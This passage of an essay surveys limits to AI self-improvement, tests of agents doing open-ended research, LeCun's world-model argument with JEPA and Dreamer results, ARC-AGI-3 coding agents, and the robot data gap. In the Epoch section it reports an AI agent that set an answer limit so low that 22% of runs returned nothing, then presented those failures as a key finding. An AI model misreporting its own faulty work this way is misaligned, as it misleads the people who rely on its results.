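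Training takes time as well. If each new model needs three months of training, ten generations take at least two and a half years, however fast the research goes. Forethought replies that efficiency gains can shorten training runs and experiments, as they have in the past. A lab that doubles its training efficiency could train an equally capable model in half the time. But the more of that gain it uses to shorten training, the less it has left to make the model more capable.

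### The limit from data

Software progress may owe more to better training data than to better algorithms. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tested this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public model recipe and one public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from the whole web.

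In a comparison of models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains overlapped, so using the newest of both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, rather than the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The result covers only the prediction stage of training, at very small scale. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have less room for poor material. Much of the work on model design also went into making large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, and that benefit hardly shows up in a small experiment. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar case a year earlier but cited signs that algorithms were starting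 to matter more, including new optimizers and the success of reinforcement learning.

A self-sustaining loop depends on whether AI can make the data improvements itself. Patel argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it can, because past gains came mainly from better ways to filter text and produce synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, and agents could test each filter by training a small model on the text it keeps.

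The study supports the part of this reply about filtering but did not test synthetic data. Most of its collections were different selections from the same web archive. Filtering a fixed archive must eventually stop producing improvements, so the long-run case depends on synthetic data, on which Patel and Han have no results.

Forethought expects two slowdowns. First, once AI is better than human experts, it will have to create better training examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one. Labs now improve their data partly by paying experts for demonstrations and by building exercises from human-written software. Second, AI will initially be poor at working with its own inventions. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, whereas a technique that an AI discovered last week would have almost none.

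Forethought argues that these handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, so progress still accelerates. In the growth model, such a handicap lowers c but does not change r. The conclusion holds only if the handicap stays constant. If good data gets harder to make as AI improves, β rises and r falls. Forethought gives reasons for expecting a constant handicap, but has no measurements of AI working far above human level.

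An explosion in AI research would still leave AI without data on most other jobs. Forethought expects the automated researchers to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A thousand people in each job could then together record 300 years of experience in four months. Forethought's best argument is that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. For example, the AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly. But Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will become as efficient as human learning, and also considers other approaches, such as models that learn much more while working.

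### The limit from a fixed test

An agent that improves by keeping changes that raise its score can improve only while the score distinguishes good changes from bad ones. If two versions both score 100 out of 100, the test can't show which is better. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a method that tries to avoid this by improving the agent and its evaluator together.

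The Cambridge team and its collaborators keep the evaluator fixed during each phase so that scores remain comparable. At a checkpoint, they may replace it with a new evaluator that does better on examples whose correct grades they already trust. They then discard the old scores and continue the search under the harder standard. A panel of AI judges accepted papers from the resulting AI writers 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as papers from earlier self-improving agents, and the improved graders of mathematical proofs were 9% more accurate. The team calls the work preliminary.

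The experiment shows that a rising standard can help, but people still supply the trusted examples. Correct grades are fairly easy to obtain for proofs but may not exist for an untried research direction, and an AI panel's approval is weak evidence that a paper is good.

Cindy Wu raised the same difficulty in a reply to Patel on X, arguing that improving a metric is the easy part and that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into metrics a system can't game. Patel answered that several broad measures would suit any kind of AI, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Such tests would be hard to pass by narrow tuning, but they are little help in choosing which of a hundred research ideas to pursue next. An agent would need a signal that takes fewer resources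 to obtain for its daily decisions.

### The limit from complexity

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses "lossy self-improvement" to describe a loop that keeps working but loses part of each gain to growing complexity. A training system with 20 interacting components has 190 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 40 components has 780. Each new technique has to work with everything already in the system, so engineers spend more time on integration and less on discovery.

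In the growth model, β measures how much harder progress gets as software improves, which includes the difficulty added by growing complexity. AI systems have been growing more complex for years while efficiency kept rising, so estimates of r from that history already include some of this difficulty. Coding agents may also handle integration better than people do. But the estimates would be too optimistic if complexity grew faster once agents made thousands of changes that no person had time to understand.

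### Can agents handle open-ended research?

The model also assumes that AI can do all of the research. Most tests of this, including the weak-to-strong experiment, give agents a fixed score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, which has no fixed score. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

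The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when data in tables has drifted from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for computing and full access to the web.

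The authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, said the agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding that no useful signal existed after trying only a few that failed.

Both graders found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and quickly abandoned them. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never returned to them, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

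Criticism didn't help much either. The agents had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can judge research reliably, developers could use them to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell good research from bad or just rejects everything.

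The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and compiled complete papers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team already considered runaway self-improvement unlikely. They repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw most of the same failures, so a fault in their setup is a less likely explanation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released more capable models since.

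*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) went further by letting agents choose what to study. Two AI models reviewed the five resulting papers. On a five-point scale, they gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. AI reviewers are a weaker check than expert authors, but they found a similar pattern of competent work on unambitious questions.

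In October, Epoch AI tested six newer models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on a scoring guide where 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task. They did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

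In November, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The tests fit the evidence that AI already speeds up research, because faster engineering helps even when people choose the direction. But human judgment would then be another fixed input, like experiment compute. If human judgment made up a third of labor's half share in the growth model, AI labor would have a weight of one third and r would have to exceed 3. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. If it is mostly improving scores, as Patel believes, the failures matter less.

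### Why Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Patel asked two forecasters this question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a software-only explosion a 10–20% chance in the next three years. It would require AI to become many orders of magnitude more efficient at using the same chips and roughly the same human-made data before the feedback loop died out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that this would happen.

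The size of the extrapolation supports this caution. If software doubles in efficiency every six months, ten years of progress is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold improvement. Even a good historical estimate of r would not show that r stays above the threshold through another millionfold improvement on fixed hardware.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks an explosion is more likely than not. Kokotajlo believes labs are close to automating the whole research process, progress will probably accelerate a great deal once they do, and weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. An automated lab could work on its models' weaknesses, so today's limits need not be permanent. But agents can't run the whole process until they can recognize a dead end and start again, so labs would have to fix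 that weakness before the explosion could speed up their work.

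## Does general intelligence need a separately trained world model?

Kokotajlo expects automated labs to fix AI's remaining weaknesses fairly quickly. LeCun thinks the way language models are trained leaves them unable to predict what an action will do in the physical world. If he is right, faster research on language models won't fix this weakness, and some effort has to go to a different kind of system.

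Quanta Magazine reports that LeCun, Hassabis and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential. The dispute is over whether developers must train a world model separately or can get one from the systems they already build.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, gave an argument that comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

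1. To handle a new task, an agent has to plan, and planning requires predicting the consequences of possible actions.
2. The physical world reaches an agent as continuous, noisy data with a great many values at once, such as video or sensor readings.
3. Learning to predict tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, does not teach a system to predict consequences in such data.
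4. Therefore, language models alone will not reach human-level AI.

LeCun says "human-level AI" because he thinks "artificial general intelligence" makes no sense, given how specialized human intelligence is. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), which covers a later talk, reports that he doesn't deny that language models are useful. He also doesn't promise quick results from the alternative. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path.

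The first premise rests on LeCun's contrast between a language-model agent, which he says goes straight from a situation to an action, and a planner, which imagines the results of several actions and picks the best. For example, someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris first works out that they need to reach the airport, then whether to take a taxi or a train, and then how to get down to the street. LeCun wants AI to plan at several levels like this, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail.

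Coding agents can often do without such predictions because they can run a program, see what happens and undo the change, as Karpathy's agent does. A robot can't undo breaking a glass, so the premise is more persuasive for physical work than for software.

LeCun also compares the amount of data in text and in vision. A large language model learns from about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that two million optic nerve fibers each carry about one byte a second, for a total of roughly 110 trillion bytes. Vision can therefore supply as much raw data as nearly all public text, but that data may be less useful because one moment of vision is almost identical to the next. People born blind also develop general intelligence without visual data, though they do have touch and hearing.

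The better support for the third premise is that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but no one can list every possible next video frame. Suppose a ball hits a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A pixel on the left will be 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if it doesn't. If the model predicts x for that pixel, its average squared error is ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = ½. The best prediction is therefore a gray smear on both sides of the post, which matches neither outcome. Modern video generators avoid the smear by sampling one possible future at a time, but they still have to generate all of its visual detail, including every leaf and shadow.

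Even if the premises are true, the conclusion needs further assumptions. One is that human-level AI must include competence in the physical world, which cognitive definitions of AGI mostly leave out. The word "alone" also limits the conclusion, because labs train their models on images and video as well as text, and a language-model agent can write or run a simulator when it needs one.

### How a JEPA learns

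LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts compressed representations called embeddings. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video.

They hid patches of each clip and passed the visible part through one encoder, a network that turns video into embeddings. A second encoder processed the complete clip. A third network, the predictor, took the first encoder's output and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicted the second encoder's output for those patches. The loss was the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual outputs. If the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.9) and the second encoder outputs (0.3, 0.5), the differences are 0.1 and 0.4, so the loss is 0.25.

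Training changes the first encoder as well as the predictor, so the embeddings can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a moving ball. Leaving out detail makes the embeddings abstract, but not necessarily smaller than the original. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 turns a frame with 196,608 color values into 360,448 numbers.

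The method can fail in a way researchers call collapse. If both encoders output zeros for every video, the predictor can also output zeros and have no error, but the embeddings then contain no information. Assran and colleagues prevented this by making the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first and never adjusting it directly to reduce the error. A constant output would still give zero error, but training no longer pushes both encoders toward it.

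Another approach adds a penalty to the loss. In the version that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses, the system trains on

L = average of ‖P(E(o_t), a_t) − E(o_{t+1})‖² + λR(E)

where o_t is the observation at time t, a_t is the action, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term measures the error in predicting the next embedding. R(E) is large when the embeddings lack variety, and λ sets how much that counts. Encoders that output only zeros would make the first term zero but the second one large.

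The formula includes an action, which ordinary internet video doesn't record. Assran and colleagues therefore added actions in a second stage. They kept the trained encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The predictor took the current embedding, the arm's position and a movement command, and learned to predict the embedding of the frame a quarter of a second later.

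### How it plans

The user gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the right place, and the encoder turns it into an embedding. The planner then looks for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that embedding.

The planner searches by repeated sampling. Suppose an action is a distance to move right, and the model predicts that moving *a* centimeters leaves the arm |*a* − 6| centimeters from the goal. The planner tries −2, 1, 4 and 9, which give predicted distances of 8, 5, 2 and 3. It keeps the best two, 4 and 9, and draws its next guesses around their average of 6.5. After several rounds, the guesses cluster near 6. The robot makes only the first movement of the plan, then takes a new picture and plans again, so it can correct for a bad prediction.

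Assran and colleagues planned with V-JEPA 2 using 800 guesses in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. They also tried Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, which took four minutes per action with only 80 guesses per round. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions would take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Part of the difference may be due to size, since Cosmos had 7 billion parameters and the V-JEPA 2 predictor had 300 million.

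Looking further ahead is harder because small errors accumulate when the model uses its own predictions as input, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans.

### Results on real robots

Assran and colleagues tested their system on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. For pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system three pictures: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the finished state.

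Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (*RoboJEPA*, 2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They gave the robot only a picture of the finished state. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) describes a planner that scores plans by likelihood instead of by distance to the goal. The planner's developers first fine-tuned its model on 200 recordings from the arm it would control.

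| Experiment | Robot data | Goal | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues | 62 hours | one picture | grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% |
| Assran and colleagues | 62 hours | three pictures | pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% |
| Zholus and colleagues, largest model | 6,692 hours with recorded actions | one picture | grasp / lift / pick and place | 67% / 50% / 27% |
| *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* | 29,500 recordings, plus 200 from the same arm | one picture | average of five simple tasks | 85% |
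| *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* | the same | typed instruction | average of the same five tasks | 94% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The reported pick-and-place success rate is much lower in 2026 than in 2025, but Zholus and colleagues removed the intermediate pictures, so the robot had to work out for itself that it should first grasp the object. Each 2025 figure also comes from only 20 trials, and 16 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92%.

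The 94% is impressive, but the tasks were short, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, and the model had practice data from the same arm. When an operator typed four instructions in a row, the arm completed all four in 11 of 15 attempts.

Zholus and colleagues also ran two robot models that act without a planner. One was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements directly. It succeeded at pick-and-place 53% of the time, about twice as often as the largest RoboJEPA. It succeeded at grasping only 5% of the time and never at lifting, possibly because its training data contained few instructions with verbs like "lift." They warn against a strict comparison, since the models differed in their training and in how they received the goal. Still, the results fit a weaker form of LeCun's first premise,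 in which a robot can do familiar tasks without predicting the consequences of its actions but benefits from prediction on less familiar ones.

Combining the two approaches may work better than either alone. *LeWAM* (2026) presents a single model that proposes actions directly and uses its own predictions to choose among them. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the model raised planning success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of object contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with a distant goal.

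Zholus and colleagues found that larger training runs improve models predictably. In a simulated kitchen, models learned to move the arm to a position at around 10²⁰ training operations and to carry an object at around 3 × 10²⁰. Going around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and pushing an object toward a target took about 10²². But the fitted curve for prediction error was already close to its floor, so more computing power with the same data and training method would bring little improvement. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered the floor, which suggests that better methods could still bring large improvements.

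### Models that generate the world

In his lecture, LeCun says world models should not be simulators or video generators. Google DeepMind and World Labs are building both.

Ordinary video generators often lose track of a scene. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of a dog that loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat, which then turns into a sofa. A generative world model has to keep the scene consistent while someone acts in it.

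Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* presents the newest Genie model, which turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore and change in real time. Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026) reports that the model adds realistic physics and sound, and that only selected testers had access when Google announced it in October. According to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), Google's Gemini language models run in the background to keep the world consistent, but longer sessions still produce visible errors. The developers are thus using language models to support a world model, which makes the choice between the two less clear-cut.

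Genie and World Labs' Marble are hard to score because exploring a scene has no fixed goal. A generated snowy mountain can look right but respond wrongly to a push. 蒋 describes Marble as essentially a 3D video generator and Genie 3 as a video game simulator. For 蒋, a "world model" in the full sense is something inside an agent that lets it predict the results of its decisions.

Dreamer 4 comes closer to that and has clearer measurements. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) asked a person to attempt 16 *Minecraft* tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside the model's imitation of the game. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 but only 5 in the best earlier model tested, partly because that model generated large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. However, Dreamer 4 keeps only 9.6 seconds of history,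 and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

### Training an agent inside a world model

Hafner and colleagues trained the Dreamer 4 agent in three stages. In the first, the world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play to predict what would follow each mouse movement and key press. In the second, they added outputs that imitate the players' actions and predict whether a task, such as making a pickaxe, has succeeded.

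In the last stage, the agent practiced in the world model instead of the game. Each imagined stretch of play began from a moment in a recording. The agent picked an action, the world model predicted the next moment, and this repeated. The success predictor scored the imagined play, and reinforcement learning made actions that did better than expected more likely. The agent could therefore find strategies the human players had not shown.

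The team then ran 1,000 one-hour games in the real *Minecraft*, each in a new random world. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but it found a diamond in only 0.7%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one. The team had also given the agent the sequence of intermediate tasks that leads to diamonds.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer found diamonds without any human recordings, but it practiced for 100 million steps in the game itself. That much trial and error is acceptable in a game but usually too slow and dangerous for a robot. Dreamer 4's seven successes matter because it learned entirely from recordings.

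The model also needed few recordings with actions attached. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85% to 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure of image quality. If this carries over from *Minecraft* to real video, ordinary footage could supply most of the knowledge that robots lack data for.

In Dreamer 4, agents that learned only by imitation did better when they started from its video-trained world model than from Gemma 3, which Google had trained on language and images with far more data and computing power. This supports part of LeCun's argument, because it suggests that predicting video teaches something useful that language and image training had missed. But Dreamer 4 learns to reconstruct pixels, which counts against his claim that generative methods don't work for data like video.

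Hafner doubts that an AI's representation of the world should be compressed as far as LeCun proposes. Tests in *Minecraft* can't show which of them is right, because the game's blocks are much simpler than cloth or liquids.

A JEPA's predictions are also hard to inspect. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that they contain no readable picture, so conventional software can't use them directly. The standard version predicts a single outcome, so the bouncing-ball problem returns whenever the plan depends on which way the ball bounces. Researchers have proposed JEPAs that represent several possible futures, but have studied them only in theory and on toy problems.

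### Mitchell's complaint

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that "world model" has become a label for everything current AI lacks. She says researchers have not agreed on what such a model should represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence. She thinks world models would bring real improvements, but expects human-like intelligence to need much more, including metacognition, a system's awareness of what it does and doesn't know.

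The MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that people switch among many world models, including models of what other people are thinking. Tenenbaum doubts that making today's systems bigger would reproduce this.

LeCun's conclusion is hard to test because the term "world model" is vague. Critics of language models can attribute any failure to a missing world model, while supporters can attribute any success to one that formed without separate training. The taxi study avoided this problem by testing how a model handled closed streets, but it did not test a general-purpose agent. A coding agent in 2026 can put the street map in a program, delete the closed streets and search for a new route, even if its own network contains no coherent map.

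### Agents that write their own world models

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tries this approach on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The player gets a grid and a few possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by experimenting.

Rodionov's coding agent writes its theory of the game as a Python program. One line might specify that an action moves the blue square one cell to the right unless there is a wall. The agent replays its earlier moves in the program and compares the predictions with what happened. If they differ, it revises the program. It then uses the program to search for a winning sequence before making moves in the real game.

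Rodionov's programs predict the result of an imagined action, so they fit the definition of a world model that LeCun gave at Brown. However, nobody trained them on sensory data; a language model wrote them while playing.

A follow-up paper, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tested which parts of the method mattered. One agent only had to keep a written description of the game. A second also had to maintain a program. A third received regular prompts to simplify its program, and the fourth also had to make the program reproduce every recorded frame exactly. All four played the same 25 public games. A score of 100 means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

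| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Program with simplification | Program with simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The full method always scored highest, but using a better language model with more time to reason usually raised the score more. Requiring a program without the rest of the method lowered the score in three of the four rows. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the agent that kept only a description finished all 183 levels in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The full method scored slightly higher, 98.8 against 96.0, but used more than three times as much compute.

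The agents may still have needed code, because even the description-only agent could write short programs while it worked. The scores are also an imperfect measure of how well the agents handle new games. The public games are easier than the private ones, each agent played each game once, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so their training data may have included material about the games.

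The official scores rose just as sharply. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

### Do game scores show physical understanding?

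These results are strong evidence against the broad claim that language-model agents can't predict the consequences of their actions. Without a separately trained world model, the agents worked out unfamiliar rules from a few experiments, used those rules to look ahead and often needed fewer moves than people.

But ARC-AGI-3 avoids the difficulty in LeCun's second premise. Each frame is a 64-by-64 grid of cells with a limited set of symbols, and token prediction handles that kind of data well. The rules are regular enough for a short program to reproduce a frame exactly, though a program that fits every past move may still be wrong about a situation the agent has not yet met.

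Rodionov's checking method would fail in a kitchen, where no program could predict every pixel of a towel as it folds. An agent would first have to decide which differences matter, such as whether the towel is still on the table, and which it can ignore, such as the exact shadow of each crease. A JEPA's encoder is meant to learn that distinction from video. Rodionov did not test noisy or real-world environments and says the results may not carry over to them.

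The case for a separately trained world model is much stronger for Physical AGI than for cognitive AGI. Language-model agents can already build predictive models of worlds with clear rules, while the best evidence for training on video comes from robots and *Minecraft*. That evidence shows that training on video helps, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires it.

If robots do need such a model, coding agents could still do much of the work of developing it. Zholus and colleagues found that a model's prediction error on recorded video was a good guide to how well it would plan. Calculating that error doesn't require moving a robot, so an agent could test thousands of changes to a world model, much as Karpathy's agent tests changes to a language model. Prediction error is an imperfect guide, though. Among models trained to predict only two steps ahead, smaller ones often beat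 larger ones at getting around an obstacle, and the researchers discovered this only by making the models act.

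## Does general intelligence have to wait for robots?

AGI might have to wait for robots for either of two reasons. A mind may need to learn through a body to become general, in which case text, code and video will never be enough. Or "AGI" may include physical work by definition, so a system that can't clear a table hasn't reached it, however well it reasons. Evidence can support or undermine the first claim, but settling the second only requires people to agree on what "AGI" means.

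### Learning through a body

Backers of world models often argue that AI can't become truly intelligent from reading alone. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. The task involves the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them, and Hebert considers it much more complex than predicting the next word.

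The mug example shows that physical skill is hard to acquire, but not that reasoning depends on it. Showing that would require a kind of reasoning at which systems without bodies keep failing, and fewer candidates remain. Language models have solved a Millennium Prize problem and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. People born with severe paralysis can also develop ordinary intelligence, although they still see, hear and interact with others.

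A weaker and more plausible claim is that an agent may have to act and observe the results, because watching alone often can't separate a cause from a coincidence. But a coding agent already acts and observes the results without a physical body when it changes a program and runs it again.

A system without a body can pass Hendrycks and colleagues' test for AGI, which leaves out motor skills. But physical AGI can't arrive until robots work well.

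### From camera image to motor command

Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) represents such a model as π(A_t | o_t), the probability of the robot's next several movements, A_t, given its situation, o_t. The situation consists of the camera images, the written instruction and the robot's readings of its own position.

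Suppose someone tells a robot to "put the cup in the sink." A vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, turns the instruction and a picture of the scene into numbers that represent, among other things, where the cup is. An action module turns those numbers into movements. The model learns from recorded demonstrations to output what the demonstrator did next in each situation.

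RT-2, the 2023 model that introduced the term, treats movements as words. If a gripper can move up to 10 centimeters left or right, developers might divide that range into 200 one-millimeter steps. Moving 3 centimeters to the right is then "word" number 130. This lets developers reuse a language model almost unchanged, but the method is slow and works poorly for fast, delicate movements. Newer models often use flow matching, which starts from a random sequence of movements and adjusts it repeatedly until it resembles the smooth motions in the demonstrations.

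Working in chunks also lets a slow model control a fast robot. Nvidia's GR00T N1 computes 16 movements in about 64 milliseconds. At 120 movements a second, the robot needs about 133 milliseconds to carry them out, so the next chunk can be ready in time. Figure's *Helix* similarly describes a slow model that interprets the scene and the goal, and a fast one that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

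Most of these models act only on what the robot observes at that moment. That is enough to pick up a cup, but not to do a chore in which the robot has to remember which drawers it has already searched.

### Where the training data come from

The most directly useful data come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records images and movements. Each recording pairs a situation with a suitable action for that robot, but collecting an hour of data takes an hour of both the person's and the robot's time. Kadam and Parsa report that Physical Intelligence's π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data and LingBot-VLA, a 2026 model, from about 20,000. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of movements recorded in the real world.

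Video of people doing chores is much easier to collect than robot data. It shows what a hand did, but not which motor commands would make a robot do the same. Developers therefore have to estimate the missing actions or train the model to translate between human and robot movements.

Simulation can provide practice on an even larger scale. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller that learned entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. Even if each ran only at normal speed, one hour would provide 200,000 hours of practice, or about 23 years. Balance suits this method because engineers know the robot's weight and joints precisely, but they know much less about the household objects a robot might handle, such as a stranger's towels.

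Web data helps less with physical work than one might hope. Kadam and Parsa describe a test of what π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model, gained from each source of training data. Data from other robots and places made an important difference in unfamiliar homes. Web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects, and researchers could not distinguish its effect on overall success from chance.

### The robot data gap

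There is very little robot data compared with the text used to train a large language model, which LeCun puts at 30 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 1.5 billion hours to read that much. This is roughly 15,000 times as long as the Xiaomi recordings and 75,000 times as long as LingBot-VLA's.

The podcast episode *Ken Goldberg* (2025), an interview with a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses this "robot data gap" and why home humanoids may still be decades away. The gap has narrowed since then, mainly because companies have started recording people instead of robots. Figure's dataset of human activity is called Index. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week, adding about 35 minutes of experience every second. That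 is roughly 50,000 hours a day, so Index adds more than LingBot-VLA's total every ten hours. At that rate, it would still take about 80 years to reach 1.5 billion hours.

These comparisons are crude, since an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading and nobody knows how many hours a robot needs. Better methods could also reduce the hours needed. Kadam and Parsa report that DreamZero, which predicts future video along with its actions, learned from only about 500 hours of varied robot data. Its developers say it made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as leading vision-language-action models and adapts to a new robot after 30 minutes of practice data. If Forethought is right that automated researchers will find a learning method as efficient as a person's, most of the data gap will stop mattering.

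### Trials in real time

Karpathy's agent can test about 100 changes to a small language model overnight. Testing one version of a robot's software takes much longer. When Figure tested its latest model on three chores, it ran 140 trials of each, with time limits of roughly 14, 12 and 4 minutes. A full round could therefore take up to 70 hours of robot time, not counting the time spent messing up the room again between trials.

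High reliability takes even longer to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 successes in a row. At 12 minutes per attempt, that is 600 hours of testing, and any significant change to the software may mean starting over.

Automation saves some of the labor. Kadam and Parsa describe AutoEval, a system that automatically resets the scene and scores the robot, so trials can continue day and night. But the robot still moves at its normal speed, its joints wear, and someone has to repair whatever it breaks.

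### How small errors add up

Long chores require far better reliability at each step than short ones. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. Raising that success rate to 90% requires about 99.9% per step, or about a tenth as many errors.

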